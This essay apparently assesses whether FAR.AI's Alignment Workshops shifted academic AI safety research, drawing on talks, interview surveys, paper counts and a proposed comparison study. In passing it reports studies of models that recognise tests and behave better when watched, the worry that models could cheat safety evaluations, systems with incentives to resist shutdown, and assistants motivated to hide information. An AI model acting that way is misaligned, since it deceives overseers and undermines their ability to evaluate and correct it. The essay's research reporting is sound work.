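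The workshops continued to cover interpretability, but the aims presented became less ambitious. Chris Olah spoke in San Francisco about reverse-engineering neural networks. In San Diego, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained why his team had given up on understanding models completely and now judged its methods by their performance on practical tasks. Atticus Geiger argued in Seoul that labelling part of a network "deception" proves nothing unless researchers show what that part does.

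Discussion of governance probably grew more than the table suggests, because much of it took place in sessions the count leaves out. The Seoul workshop, for example, had a panel on regulation with officials from the EU, Britain and South Korea.

The biggest gap is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, make decisions and understand itself as part of the world. It has a long history on the alignment forums, but none of the 47 talks in the table is mainly about it. The closest was in New Orleans, where Gleave mentioned in passing Alex Turner's proof that agents in some simple environments tend to acquire resources. Formal theory did come up in Seoul, where Jesse Hoogland launched Resolution, an organisation that plans to use it to give automated safety research a firmer basis. Agent foundations has few experiments and little connection to existing models,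 so it is about the hardest part of alignment to present to this audience in fifteen minutes.

The workshops' vocabulary changed along with their subjects. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, the opening panel was about reliability. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton compared AI with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers certify a system on several measures. Gleave wanted a technical standard that would give people more than 99% confidence that a system was safe. Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University divided loss of control into a misaligned goal, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade oversight, so that researchers could measure each one. Christiano's argument contains all three, but Dong's version does not use the word "takeover".

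### Did the workshops lead academic interest or follow it?

Situational awareness is the best evidence that the workshops were ahead of research. When Cotra presented it in February 2023, she had to rely on Microsoft's Sydney chatbot and some invented graphs as evidence. Ten months later in New Orleans, Owain Evans talked about "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model uses facts from its training that don't appear in the prompt. A LessWrong entry similarly describes situational awareness as a strong form of "out-of-context meta-learning". Evans reported that even GPT-4 struggled with complex out-of-context reasoning, but warned that later models might use it to cheat on safety tests.

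By December 2025, researchers had measured how often models were aware of being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said this awareness had only really become an issue that year. The rate was 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in some experimental models. Researchers who suppressed the awareness saw more covert harmful behaviour, and those who induced it saw less. In Seoul, Wang reported that models adjusted their behaviour according to the probability they were given that someone was watching.

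These results, which came more than two years after Cotra's talk, fit her fearful reading quite well. They don't confirm all of it, because a model that behaves better during a test may not have a long-term goal to protect.

Even on situational awareness, the workshop was ahead of most academics but not of alignment researchers. Cotra told her audience that Evans was already trying to measure it, and LessWrong's *Situational Awareness* page lists two papers on the subject that he later co-wrote.

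On most other subjects, the programmes followed research already under way. Steinhardt traced learning from human feedback to earlier work on robots. Hendrycks had been working for six years on anomaly detection, another problem he suggested, and said there was already a literature on trojans. Many of the professors who gave lightning talks in San Francisco also seem to have started from their own research. Aleksander Madry of MIT, for example, presented datamodels, a way of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, as "a new approach to alignment".

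The later workshops covered problems that had already appeared in AI products. San Diego had talks on coding agents and jailbreaks, by then everyday problems for AI companies, and Stephen Casper had counted about 7,000 downloadable models whose safeguards people had deliberately removed. Academics could have learned about any of these from the news. In early 2023, they were much less likely to have come across the training game unless they read the forums or knew somebody who did.

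## What did participating academics do afterwards?

FAR.AI has published many hours of talks from the Alignment Workshops but very little about what participants did afterwards. The available evidence ranges from professors' publication records to a few compliments, and much of it concerns people who already worked on alignment or a closely related topic.

### Testimonials and evaluations

FAR.AI's *Past Events* page includes praise from researchers. Brad Knox, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin who studies how AI systems learn from people, calls the workshop "the most productive academic event per unit of time" he has been to. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, says it is becoming her "go-to event in alignment". Yoshua Bengio praises FAR.AI's conferences for coordinating work on AI safety.

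They probably mean it, but none of them describes a project that began at a workshop. Dragan was certainly interested in alignment already. In 2022 she, Stuart Russell and others published a paper on recommender systems that change what their users want.

A survey of all attendees would be much more useful, provided most of them answered. Neither FAR.AI nor its funders appear to have published one, or any other evaluation with a response rate. FAR.AI's *2024 Year in Review* counts papers, workshops and more than 1,000 visitor-days at its coworking space. The grant records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures give the purpose of the field-building money but no results. A funder that raised its support from $1.8 million to $6.65 million within a year may well have seen encouraging private evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

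Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, recommends FAR.AI to its donors and writes in *FAR AI* that the organisation has "influenced research directions in major AI labs" through its research and red-teaming. The page gives no figures or examples of a lab that changed direction. It links to FAR.AI's blog posts, newspaper coverage, the scientists' joint statement and recordings of talks, which show that FAR.AI did the work but not what anyone did in response. The claim is also about companies, so even if true, it is weak evidence about what professors did. The FAR.AI entry in Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes support for technical research and doesn't mention workshops.

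### The interviews with 97 researchers

The closest thing to a survey of participants predates FAR.AI. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and the risks of advanced AI. Gates joined FAR.AI two years later and helped lead the Vienna and Bay Area workshops. Because the interviews were one to one, they tested a more intensive approach than a workshop.

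Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five, all experts, through informal recommendations. This is a much better sample of ordinary machine learning researchers than a list of workshop speakers, though it includes only people willing to spend 40 to 60 minutes discussing AI risk with a stranger. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment.

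In each interview, Gates presented two arguments and asked whether they seemed valid. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people shutting them off or limiting them. Participants were fairly evenly split on both.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers two yes-or-no questions, and 82 (95%) replied. Of those, 51% (about 42 people) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12 people) said it had caused them to take a new action at work (Gates 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*).

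So many people replied that it is unlikely only the enthusiasts answered. ChatGPT's release also can't explain their answers, because the follow-up ended before it came out in November 2022 and made AI risk a much more common topic. But Gates both conducted the interviews and asked whether they had mattered, so some people may have said yes to be polite. There was also no comparison group of similar researchers whom Gates hadn't interviewed.

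The vague wording is a bigger problem. A yes to "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" doesn't show which beliefs changed, by how much or in which direction. Someone who came away thinking the arguments were weaker than expected could truthfully answer yes. A "new action" could mean starting a research project, reading a paper or mentioning the subject to a student.

Gates found it strange that none of the people who took a new action had said in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. This may be partly because Gates didn't ask everyone. Only 55 people answered the question about working on alignment, and Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Thirteen of the 55 were potentially interested, and almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

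These answers show why researchers can change their minds about AI risk without changing what they work on. A professor who decides that AI might be dangerous still has the same grants, students and expertise. People who didn't want to work on alignment often said that they had other priorities and skills, or that the problem wasn't theirs to solve. Gates concluded that researchers want concrete problems close to what they already do, so that they can add an alignment project without dropping their other work. The lightning talks at the Alignment Workshops are a sensible response, since professors are asked to connect alignment to their own research.

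It was also hard to predict whom an interview would affect. Neither a researcher's opinion of the two arguments nor their guess about when human-level AI would arrive predicted a lasting effect. The best predictor was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something, which had a correlation of 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect months later. FAR.AI could ask people leaving a workshop whether they had changed their mind about anything and follow up six months later, preferably also asking what they were now working on.

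### Papers that credit a workshop

Academics sometimes say in print that a meeting helped them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, thanks participants at the closing retreat of a 2023 summer fellowship, where an early version was presented, and at a workshop on AI safety in Rio de Janeiro. It also thanks Gillian Hadfield, a regular speaker at the Alignment Workshops, but not the workshops themselves.

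Similar credits to an Alignment Workshop are hard to find. This is only weak evidence against the workshops, because few people remember which conversation gave them an idea, and fewer mention it in their acknowledgements. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a newcomer describes leaving London with a clearer account of the project and a possible collaborator, but the post appeared that same month, too early to show whether either led to further work.

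FAR.AI claims that a position paper resulted from one of its smaller events, the Guaranteed Safe AI workshop, held in Berkeley on 19 April 2024. According to *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, the meeting brought together leading scientists who "had independently converged" on similar approaches.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing can't establish that a powerful AI system is safe. OpenAI had spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that has completed a million miles safely may become less safe if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around it. A system that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the most dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, closer to what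 regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear power stations.

Such a guarantee needs three things. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. In symbols, the verifier might establish that

P(the system violates S, according to M) ≤ ε

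where S is the specification, M is the world model and ε is the largest risk that society will accept. The strongest version is a proof that the system never violates S for any input. A weaker version is an estimate of the bound on the risk that becomes more reliable as the verifier uses more computing power.

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that checks orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or poison. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. The system may accept a sequence only if it can show that the risk of harm is below a cautious limit.

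Two arguments make this seem more feasible. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the verifier could be a few hundred lines of code that people can inspect, even if nobody understands the AI system that produced the proof. And a model of the world may be simpler than the system acting in it, just as the rules of chess fit on a page even though a program that plays well may be impossible to follow.

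Chess is an easy example, though, because people invented the rules. Nobody has a list of rules for how molecules cause disease, and even a flawless proof could let a dangerous sequence through if the biological model behind it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that all three parts are hard to build. They suggest monitoring the world for signs that the model is inaccurate and keeping a simpler backup system ready to take over. They present their approach as one of several to use together, including testing. They also expect smaller successes along the way, such as remote off-switches that provably work.

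### Did the Guaranteed Safe AI workshop change anyone's direction?

FAR.AI's description suggests that the scientists had mostly converged before they arrived. The paper supports this, listing seven earlier research agendas, published between 2020 and early 2024, as central examples of the approach. Eight of its 17 authors wrote or co-wrote those agendas. Several of the others had worked on parts of the problem. For example, Joseph Halpern of Cornell had co-written a formal definition of harm, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford had worked on designing controllers with mathematical proofs of safety.

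They also had earlier chances to meet. *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes a three-day meeting on "provably safe and beneficial" AI at Berkeley in October 2022, 18 months before FAR.AI's workshop. In the position paper's acknowledgements, Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark and David Dalrymple say they discovered how similar their agendas were at the Bletchley summit, the British government's AI safety meeting of November 2023, and call this "a key causal factor" in the paper's creation. They thank Gleave for his contributions and feedback but don't mention the April workshop.

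The paper came out in May 2024, about three weeks after the workshop. That is fast for 17 authors at 13 institutions, so they had probably started drafting it beforehand.

FAR.AI still deserves some of the credit. Ben Goldhaber, who ran its coworking space at the time, coordinated the project with Nora Ammann, who worked for another research nonprofit. On *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the paper, Goldhaber described authors with their own agendas working together to find what those agendas had in common. A busy professor is unlikely to volunteer to organise that kind of collaboration. The paper gave a shared name and definition to work that had gone by several names.

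Others quickly adopted the name. Horizon Omega's *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024) reports that the monthly "Provable AI Safety Seminars" changed their title to match. The Vienna Alignment Workshop that July also covered the subject, and Russell argued there that engineers should design AI to be safe from the start, as they do aircraft. GSAIS's *Guaranteed Safe AI Summit* describes a two-day meeting in San Francisco in March 2025, which Goldhaber and Ammann organised with Evan Miyazono of the nonprofit Atlas Computing.

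Whether many new people joined is less clear. Seven of the nine speakers GSAIS lists for the summit had co-written the position paper. The other two, Luke Ong and Dawn Song, were both established professors. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 100 people work on the approach full time, a range too wide to show growth. One of the outputs it lists is SafePlanBench, a test of the approach on language model agents. Zhi-Xuan, one of SafePlanBench's two authors, also co-wrote the position paper.

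Other researchers have at least noticed the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper about safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use), cites it. The AI Alignment Forum's *Guaranteed Safe AI* page, which collects posts on the subject, includes Andrew Dickson's critique of how much formal verification can do for AI safety and Ammann's reply to the approach's critics. Dickson mainly objected that nobody can model the physical world precisely enough for formal proofs to rule out the threats people care about, which seems to me the right objection to press.

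FAR.AI moved on to security testing and research on deception, and Goldhaber left in early 2025. The workshop is good evidence that FAR.AI can help people who already agree to produce something together, but it provides very little evidence that FAR.AI changes people's minds.

### Five professors, before and after

Publication records are the best evidence available, because a professor is unlikely to spend months on a paper just to be polite. The table covers five professors who had a public role at an Alignment Workshop. Some may have attended an earlier workshop, but FAR.AI doesn't publish attendee lists.

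| Professor | Role | Related work beforehand | Related work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Montreal | Keynote speaker, New Orleans, December 2023 | Testimony to the US Senate on AI risk, July 2023 | Proposal for a "cautious scientist" AI, February 2024 |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | Speaker, New Orleans, December 2023 | Provable defences for image classifiers from 2017; automated attacks on chatbots, July 2023 | A defence that interrupts a model's harmful internal states, June 2024 |
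| David Bau, Northeastern | Speaker, Vienna, July 2024 | Interpretability from 2017; erasing concepts from image generators, 2023 | Erasing dangerous knowledge from language models, October 2024 |
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | Speaker, Vienna, July 2024 | Moral decision-making by AI, 2017; voting theory for alignment, April 2024 | AI assistants that interfere with what people can see, December 2024 |
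| Brad Knox, UT Austin | Programme committee, Vienna, July 2024 | Training agents with human feedback from 2009; mistakes in designing rewards, 2021 | Helping people to give preferences that AI systems can learn from, January 2025 |

All five had worked on alignment, or something very close to it, before the relevant workshop. Knox's and Kolter's later papers plainly continue their earlier research. Knox had been studying how machines learn from human feedback for more than a decade before the Fund for Alignment Research existed. Kolter had moved from defending image classifiers to attacking chatbots by July 2023, five months before he spoke in New Orleans.

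Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, changed direction more than any of the others, and most of his research now concerns how to make AI safe. He has said that ChatGPT changed his mind, and he publicly called for a pause in training the most powerful models in March 2023. FAR.AI's first recorded contact with him was that October, at the scientists' dialogue near Oxford. He seems to have come to these meetings because he was already worried, so comparing only his papers from before and after the New Orleans workshop would exaggerate its effect.

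For Bau and Conitzer, something did change after Vienna. Bau's group had already worked out how to make an image generator forget an artist's style or a type of object. Three months after the workshop, it published a method for making language models forget hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. A conversation in Vienna might have influenced this, but the group would have had good reason to try it anyway, because it had spent years on erasing concepts and researchers elsewhere had released a standard test for this kind of forgetting in March 2024. Bau's talk in Vienna wasn't about forgetting, either. Tan reports that Bau rewrote it to explain why people need to understand the systems they depend on, after a worldwide computer failure left him stranded in a Zurich hotel that couldn't check in guests or control its lights.

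Conitzer's December 2024 paper is about an AI assistant that has a reason to hide information from the person it is helping. One of his co-authors was Scott Emmons, a founder of the Fund for Alignment Research, which makes this the best candidate for a collaboration that began through FAR.AI. But a simpler explanation is that they came together through Russell, another co-author, rather than through a workshop. Russell had already worked with Conitzer on the April paper about voting theory, and he teaches at Berkeley, where Emmons had been a doctoral student.

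Five professors are too few to establish an average effect. They also come from the group least likely to show one, because organisers offer talks and committee seats to people whose research already fits. A workshop could have had no effect on these five and still have changed the career of an attendee who never gave a talk.

FAR.AI is in a good position to find out. It could use its application forms to identify everyone who wasn't yet doing safety research, then compare the later papers of those it invited with those of similar applicants it narrowly turned down. The comparison would be imperfect but far better evidence than anything now public.

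### Did co-authors carry on?

A joint paper might change a professor's research direction more than a workshop does, since it involves months of working together on an alignment problem. Only three of the professors who co-wrote papers with Gleave through 2024 looked like possible newcomers to alignment, and none clearly changed direction as a result.

Sergey Levine, who had worked with Gleave before the Go paper, didn't co-author the follow-up on defending Go programs. In 2024 he co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose AI for robots, and he is still best known for robotics and reinforcement learning. He seems to have contributed his expertise to an alignment project without becoming an alignment researcher.

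Abate did carry on after the 2024 paper on comparing reward functions. He helped write the Guaranteed Safe AI paper and published more work on reward functions with his student Joar Skalse. But the collaboration behind the 2024 paper began earlier than FAR.AI's publication list suggests. In March 2022, a few months before the Fund's launch, Skalse, Abate, Gleave, Russell and a colleague posted a preprint on how much behaviour or stated preferences can reveal about a reward function.

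Pierre-Luc Bacon, a reinforcement learning researcher in Montreal, is the hardest to judge. He co-wrote the workshop paper on whether larger language models are harder to attack and the full version that ICML published in 2025. The first author of both was his doctoral student Nikolaus Howe, who had already co-written a paper on reward hacking in 2022. Howe may have brought the subject to Bacon, with FAR.AI providing the engineers and computing power. Both papers come from one project, so they don't show whether Bacon would choose to start another.

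Anyone counting later papers by FAR.AI's academic contacts would also need to exclude the four grant recipients listed on its *Grantmaking* page, because otherwise the count would include work the grants paid for.

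## Would academics have taken up these problems anyway?

Safety research's share of papers at the big machine learning conferences has grown more than tenfold since 2020, and the Alignment Workshops probably account for only a small part of that growth. The academics who attended them worked in a field that was already moving quickly toward safety research.

### How much safety research is there?

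The answer depends heavily on what counts as safety. The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a narrow definition. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 until ICML 2026 and picked out those on misalignment and the safety of the most advanced systems. Fairness, truthfulness and general reliability had separate categories. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) took a similar approach to 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including conferences on language processing and AI ethics, and put fairness and privacy under ethics.

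Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is much broader. It used keywords to find "responsible AI" papers at six conferences, including work on privacy, fairness and explainability as well as safety and security. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, covers English-language AI articles in general, not just conference papers. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes explainability, bias and the robustness of any AI system, but leaves out most work on privacy. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the totals up to 2023.

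| Count | Definition | Papers | Share of papers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Narrow | 999 in 2026, before NeurIPS | 8.3% |
| Silva | Narrow | 1,282 in 2025 | 6.4% |
| Stanford HAI | Includes fairness and privacy | 1,521 in 2025 | About 8% at general conferences |
| ETO | Includes fairness, but little on privacy | About 45,000 in 2018–2023 | About 2% |

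Both narrow counts jumped in 2024. LessWrong's count of safety papers rose from 101 (1.5% of the total) in 2023 to 370 (4.2%), and Silva's rose from 160 to 580. Both counts used models from the same developer, DeepSeek, so they could contain the same errors. But the increase looks real, because Stanford HAI also found a jump using keywords, which don't depend on a language model's judgement. Its count of security and safety papers rose from 276 to 521, after a slight fall the year before.

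Some of it may come from researchers whose topics changed more than their motives. Silva counts attacks on language models as safety research, but puts those on narrower systems, such as image classifiers, under reliability. A lab that switched from narrower systems to language models, as Zico Kolter's did, would therefore show up as new safety research even if its methods and motives had hardly changed. Stanford HAI's broader category stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences from 2019 to 2025, which would fit a shift of attention within an area academics already cared about.

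Academics also took up some alignment problems far more than others. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count. Only 28 (1.3%) are mainly about deception, controlling models that may be misaligned, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Of the 2,328 papers in the LessWrong count, 34 are about deception and nine are about control.

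This is the best evidence in the field-wide figures that most of the growth would have happened anyway. If the workshops had driven it, there would probably have been more growth in subjects such as deceptive alignment, which academics were unlikely to come across elsewhere. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the figures count each paper under one main subject. An interpretability paper meant to help detect deception may count only as interpretability. Counts from main conferences also leave out preprints and papers at smaller workshops, where new subjects tend to appear first.

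### Who writes it, and where?

Universities publish more safety research than companies, but companies devote a larger share of their research to it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares generative AI research from selected leading universities and AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. It counts 438 papers on safety and reliability from the universities (14% of their generative AI papers) and 255 from the companies (20% of theirs).

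Companies seem much less important under a broader definition. ETO's *AI safety*, a set of tables covering 2019 to 2024, ranks Carnegie Mellon first, with 646 articles, and has only two companies in the top ten organisations. The ten most prolific companies produced about 1,800 articles, roughly 3% of the total that ETO's national figures imply. But much of this academic work has little to do with alignment, and ETO doesn't know where all the authors worked.

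The national figures also provide a rough test of the workshops' influence. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's count grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. FAR.AI had not yet held an Alignment Workshop in Asia. India started from a low base, and such a broad count may be a poor measure of alignment research, but academics clearly didn't need a workshop nearby to start writing about safety in this wider sense.

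Stanford HAI reports something similar at conferences. China had 812 responsible AI papers in 2025, up from 322 the year before, while the American count fell from 788 to 394. The size of the American fall looks suspicious, because the count halved exactly while the worldwide total rose by 19%. China's rise is easier to believe because it agrees with ETO's figures.

A broad count also combines researchers who rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found two largely separate groups of researchers, one concerned with advanced systems and the other with present harms such as bias. It reports 83.1% homophily, a measure of how far people stick to their own group. A workshop on alignment may have had no effect on the second group, whose papers make up a good part of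 the broader totals.

### What else was happening?

The workshops began during an unusually eventful year for AI. These are the main other developments that could have drawn academics into the subject, alongside the workshops up to mid-2025:

| Date | Alignment Workshops | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | San Francisco (80 people) | Meta offers researchers LLaMA, a capable language model they can run themselves; the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opens a grant programme on safe learning systems |
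| March–May 2023 | | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models; leading scientists sign a statement comparing AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war |
| July 2023 | | Meta lets almost anyone download Llama 2; two widely cited papers on jailbreaking chatbots appear; OpenAI starts hiring for a new "Superalignment" team |
| December 2023 | New Orleans (149) | OpenAI offers $10 million in Superalignment grants |
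| July–October 2024 | Vienna (129) and Santa Cruz (160) | |
| February–July 2025 | Singapore (over 150) | Schmidt Sciences announces $10 million for AI safety research; UK AISI launches the Alignment Project |

ChatGPT gave every machine learning researcher an obvious reason to care about how language models behave. Models that anyone could download helped in a more practical way, because interpretability researchers need to see the numbers inside a network, and before 2023 few academics could do this with a model good enough to hold a useful conversation. The jailbreak papers gave researchers work to build on, such as an automated attack from Kolter and his colleagues that other labs could run, improve or try to block within a few months.

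Company hiring probably also drew academics to these problems, since doctoral students have good reason to study what employers want. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that staff at technical safety organisations grew by 21% a year. Conference papers on safety more than tripled in 2024, so jobs at those organisations can't explain much of the increase. But AI companies in general were publishing much more. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that preprints written only by people in industry rose by about 105% between 2023 and 2024.

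The timing of the grants makes them a weaker explanation for the 2024 conference papers. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership with Open Philanthropy, had up to $20 million to give and made its first awards, worth $10.9 million, in late 2023. OpenAI offered academics and nonprofits grants of $100,000 to $2 million, but applications stayed open until February 2024. NeurIPS, the last of that year's three big conferences, had its deadline in May. Few academics could have won a grant, recruited a student and finished a paper by then.

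The grants are a more plausible reason for the growth since then. Schmidt Sciences divided its $10 million among 27 projects, and The Alignment Project has over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists for research on alignment and control. Either programme gives academics more research money than the $6.65 million FAR.AI received for two years of events. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences support FAR.AI and also fund academic safety research directly, so a rise in academic papers could show that these funders' money was well spent without showing that the workshops helped.

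The workshops were also mostly too late to have caused the 2024 jump. Researchers submitted that year's ICLR papers in September 2023, when only the San Francisco workshop had taken place. By the NeurIPS deadline, the first two workshops had a combined attendance of 229, including company staff and people already working on alignment. Some of the academics ran big labs and may have passed on what they heard to many students. But attendees would have needed extraordinary influence to account for most of the 269 extra safety papers at the three conferences.

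### Did other researchers become more worried?

AI Impacts, a research project that once rented desks from FAR.AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asked them whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it currently does. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that 69% said "more" or "much more", up from 49% in 2016.

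That survey took place in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and the first Alignment Workshop. By October 2023, after both, the figure was still only about 70%, according to DailyAI. In their peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart describe broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should be a higher priority.

So the big change in opinion came before 2023, and the big change in publications came after it. Most researchers already thought somebody should do more safety research but carried on with their own work. This fits Gates's interviews, in which interested researchers often wanted a specific question or some incentive before starting. Academics therefore probably didn't need a workshop to persuade them that safety mattered. Workshops may still help people who already agree to find a problem they can work on, but the downloadable models and jailbreak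 papers did that too, for far more people.

Worry continued to grow. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

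Very few of these people can have been to an Alignment Workshop. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, and the four workshops held by then had a total attendance of 518. Even if every attendee was a different person and on the list, they would have made up only 2.6% of it.

The surveys have weaknesses. Only about 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer questions about it. The 2022 survey drew on two conferences and the later ones on six publication venues, so some of the difference between years could come from asking different people. The question about priority is about what society should do, not what researchers want to work on themselves.

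### Why dates alone can't settle it

Dates mostly rule out grants as the cause of the 2024 jump, but they can't separate the effects of events that happened close together. The New Orleans workshop ended on 11 December 2023, and OpenAI announced its Superalignment grants on 14 December. Suppose a professor attended the workshop, won one of the grants and published her first alignment paper in 2025. Her publication record would look the same whether the workshop led her to write the paper, the grant did, or she had already decided to write it after trying ChatGPT a year before the workshop.

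The rising average makes a simple before-and-after comparison even more misleading. By the LessWrong count, safety's share of conference papers roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Attendees who started at the field's average share and quadrupled it would only have kept pace with colleagues who had no contact with FAR.AI.

Who supported the research doesn't settle the question either. The LessWrong count found links to listed safety organisations, training programmes or funders in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the established safety community. Those academics may have found the subject by themselves, but a successful workshop would produce the same result, because an academic who attended and then started a project with her own students and money would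 leave no trace of FAR.AI in the paper.

The causes may also have depended on each other. ChatGPT could have made a professor willing to attend a workshop, the workshop could have given her a research question, and an open model could have let her answer it. If she needed all three to write her paper, it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed. One can still ask how many such papers would not have been written if FAR.AI had held no workshops and everything else had stayed the same.

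### A study that could answer the question

FAR.AI's application forms already contain most of the information needed to compare people it invited with people it narrowly turned down. There must be some applicants whom FAR.AI could reasonably have accepted or rejected. Among these, those who got in and those who didn't should be fairly similar. They all wanted to come, and ChatGPT, open models and new grants were available to all of them.

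For this study, FAR.AI would score the workshop applications, mark the borderline ones and save the list before sending any invitations. Ideally it would then choose among the borderline applicants by lottery, which would remove any difference in how promising the committee thought the invited and uninvited ones were. The study should concentrate on academics who say they don't yet work on safety.

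Researchers would then collect everyone's papers from the two or three years before and after the workshop. A shorter period would miss projects still in progress or under review. Whoever classifies the papers shouldn't know who attended, so they should see only titles and abstracts. They should also decide in advance what counts as an alignment paper.

Silva's method could do much of the sorting, but not all of it. When a second model repeated the work, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. They agreed 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper, but they would often have agreed by chance because most papers passed that test. Their agreement on this second question was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People should therefore read the doubtful cases, which are likely to include papers by academics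 who added a sentence about alignment to work they were doing anyway.

The calculation is simple. Let *A* be the share of attendees who published an alignment paper in a given period, and *N* the share of near-miss applicants who did. The estimated effect is:

(*A* after − *A* before) − (*N* after − *N* before)

The second bracket estimates how much the attendees would have changed without the workshop. Here is an example with invented numbers, for 100 people in each group:

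| Invented example | Two years before | Two years after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees with an alignment paper | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Near-miss applicants with an alignment paper | 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Difference in the rise | | | 6 |

The number of attendees publishing on alignment tripled, but the number among people who did not attend nearly tripled too. The workshop's estimated effect is six extra people per hundred, so three-quarters of the rise among attendees would have happened without it.

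This assumes that, without the workshop, both groups' output would have changed by the same amount. Researchers could partly check this by looking at whether the two groups' output moved together in earlier years. If the attendees' output was already growing faster, the estimate would wrongly include that earlier trend in the workshop's effect.

The groups won't stay fully separate, either. Someone who misses out on one workshop may get into the next, and others may watch the recordings or hear about the talks from a colleague who went. The study should still count everyone in their original group, because moving persistent applicants in with the attendees would bring back the selection effect the study was designed to remove. The result would then probably understate the benefit of attending. It would also apply only to borderline applicants, and a famous professor whom FAR.AI would have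 invited anyway might respond quite differently.

The biggest practical difficulty is sample size. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the invented result would be around 15 percentage points either way, so six extra people could easily be luck. Each group would need at least 500 or so people to distinguish an effect that small from chance. No workshop so far has been nearly that big, so a single workshop could reveal only a very large effect, and FAR.AI would have to combine applicants from many workshops to detect a small one.

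## How does FAR.AI's choice of audience differ from writing for forums first?

Adam Gleave wanted to change what ordinary AI researchers work on well before FAR.AI existed. In August 2019, while a doctoral student, he explained in an interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, that he worked on safety because he thought a few extra people could have a very large effect, especially if they pushed the rest of the research community to pay more attention to important problems. FAR.AI's papers and workshops are an attempt to draw that attention.

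Other alignment groups have mostly written for people who need less persuading. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have all put much of their work on blogs and forums. ARC works on mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. Redwood develops and tests safeguards for AI systems that may be misaligned. MIRI spent years on the theory of ideal agents and now also studies how governments could restrict AI.

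### What changes with the reader

| | Conference paper | Forum or blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Machine learning researchers, most of whom don't work on safety | People who already work on AI safety, including some at AI companies |
| Assumed knowledge | Machine learning methods, but nothing about alignment | Alignment vocabulary and earlier posts |
| Speed | Immediate as a preprint, months for acceptance | The same day |
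| Criticism | A few anonymous reviewers, who ask whether the work is sound and new | Anyone who turns up, often asking whether the work matters |
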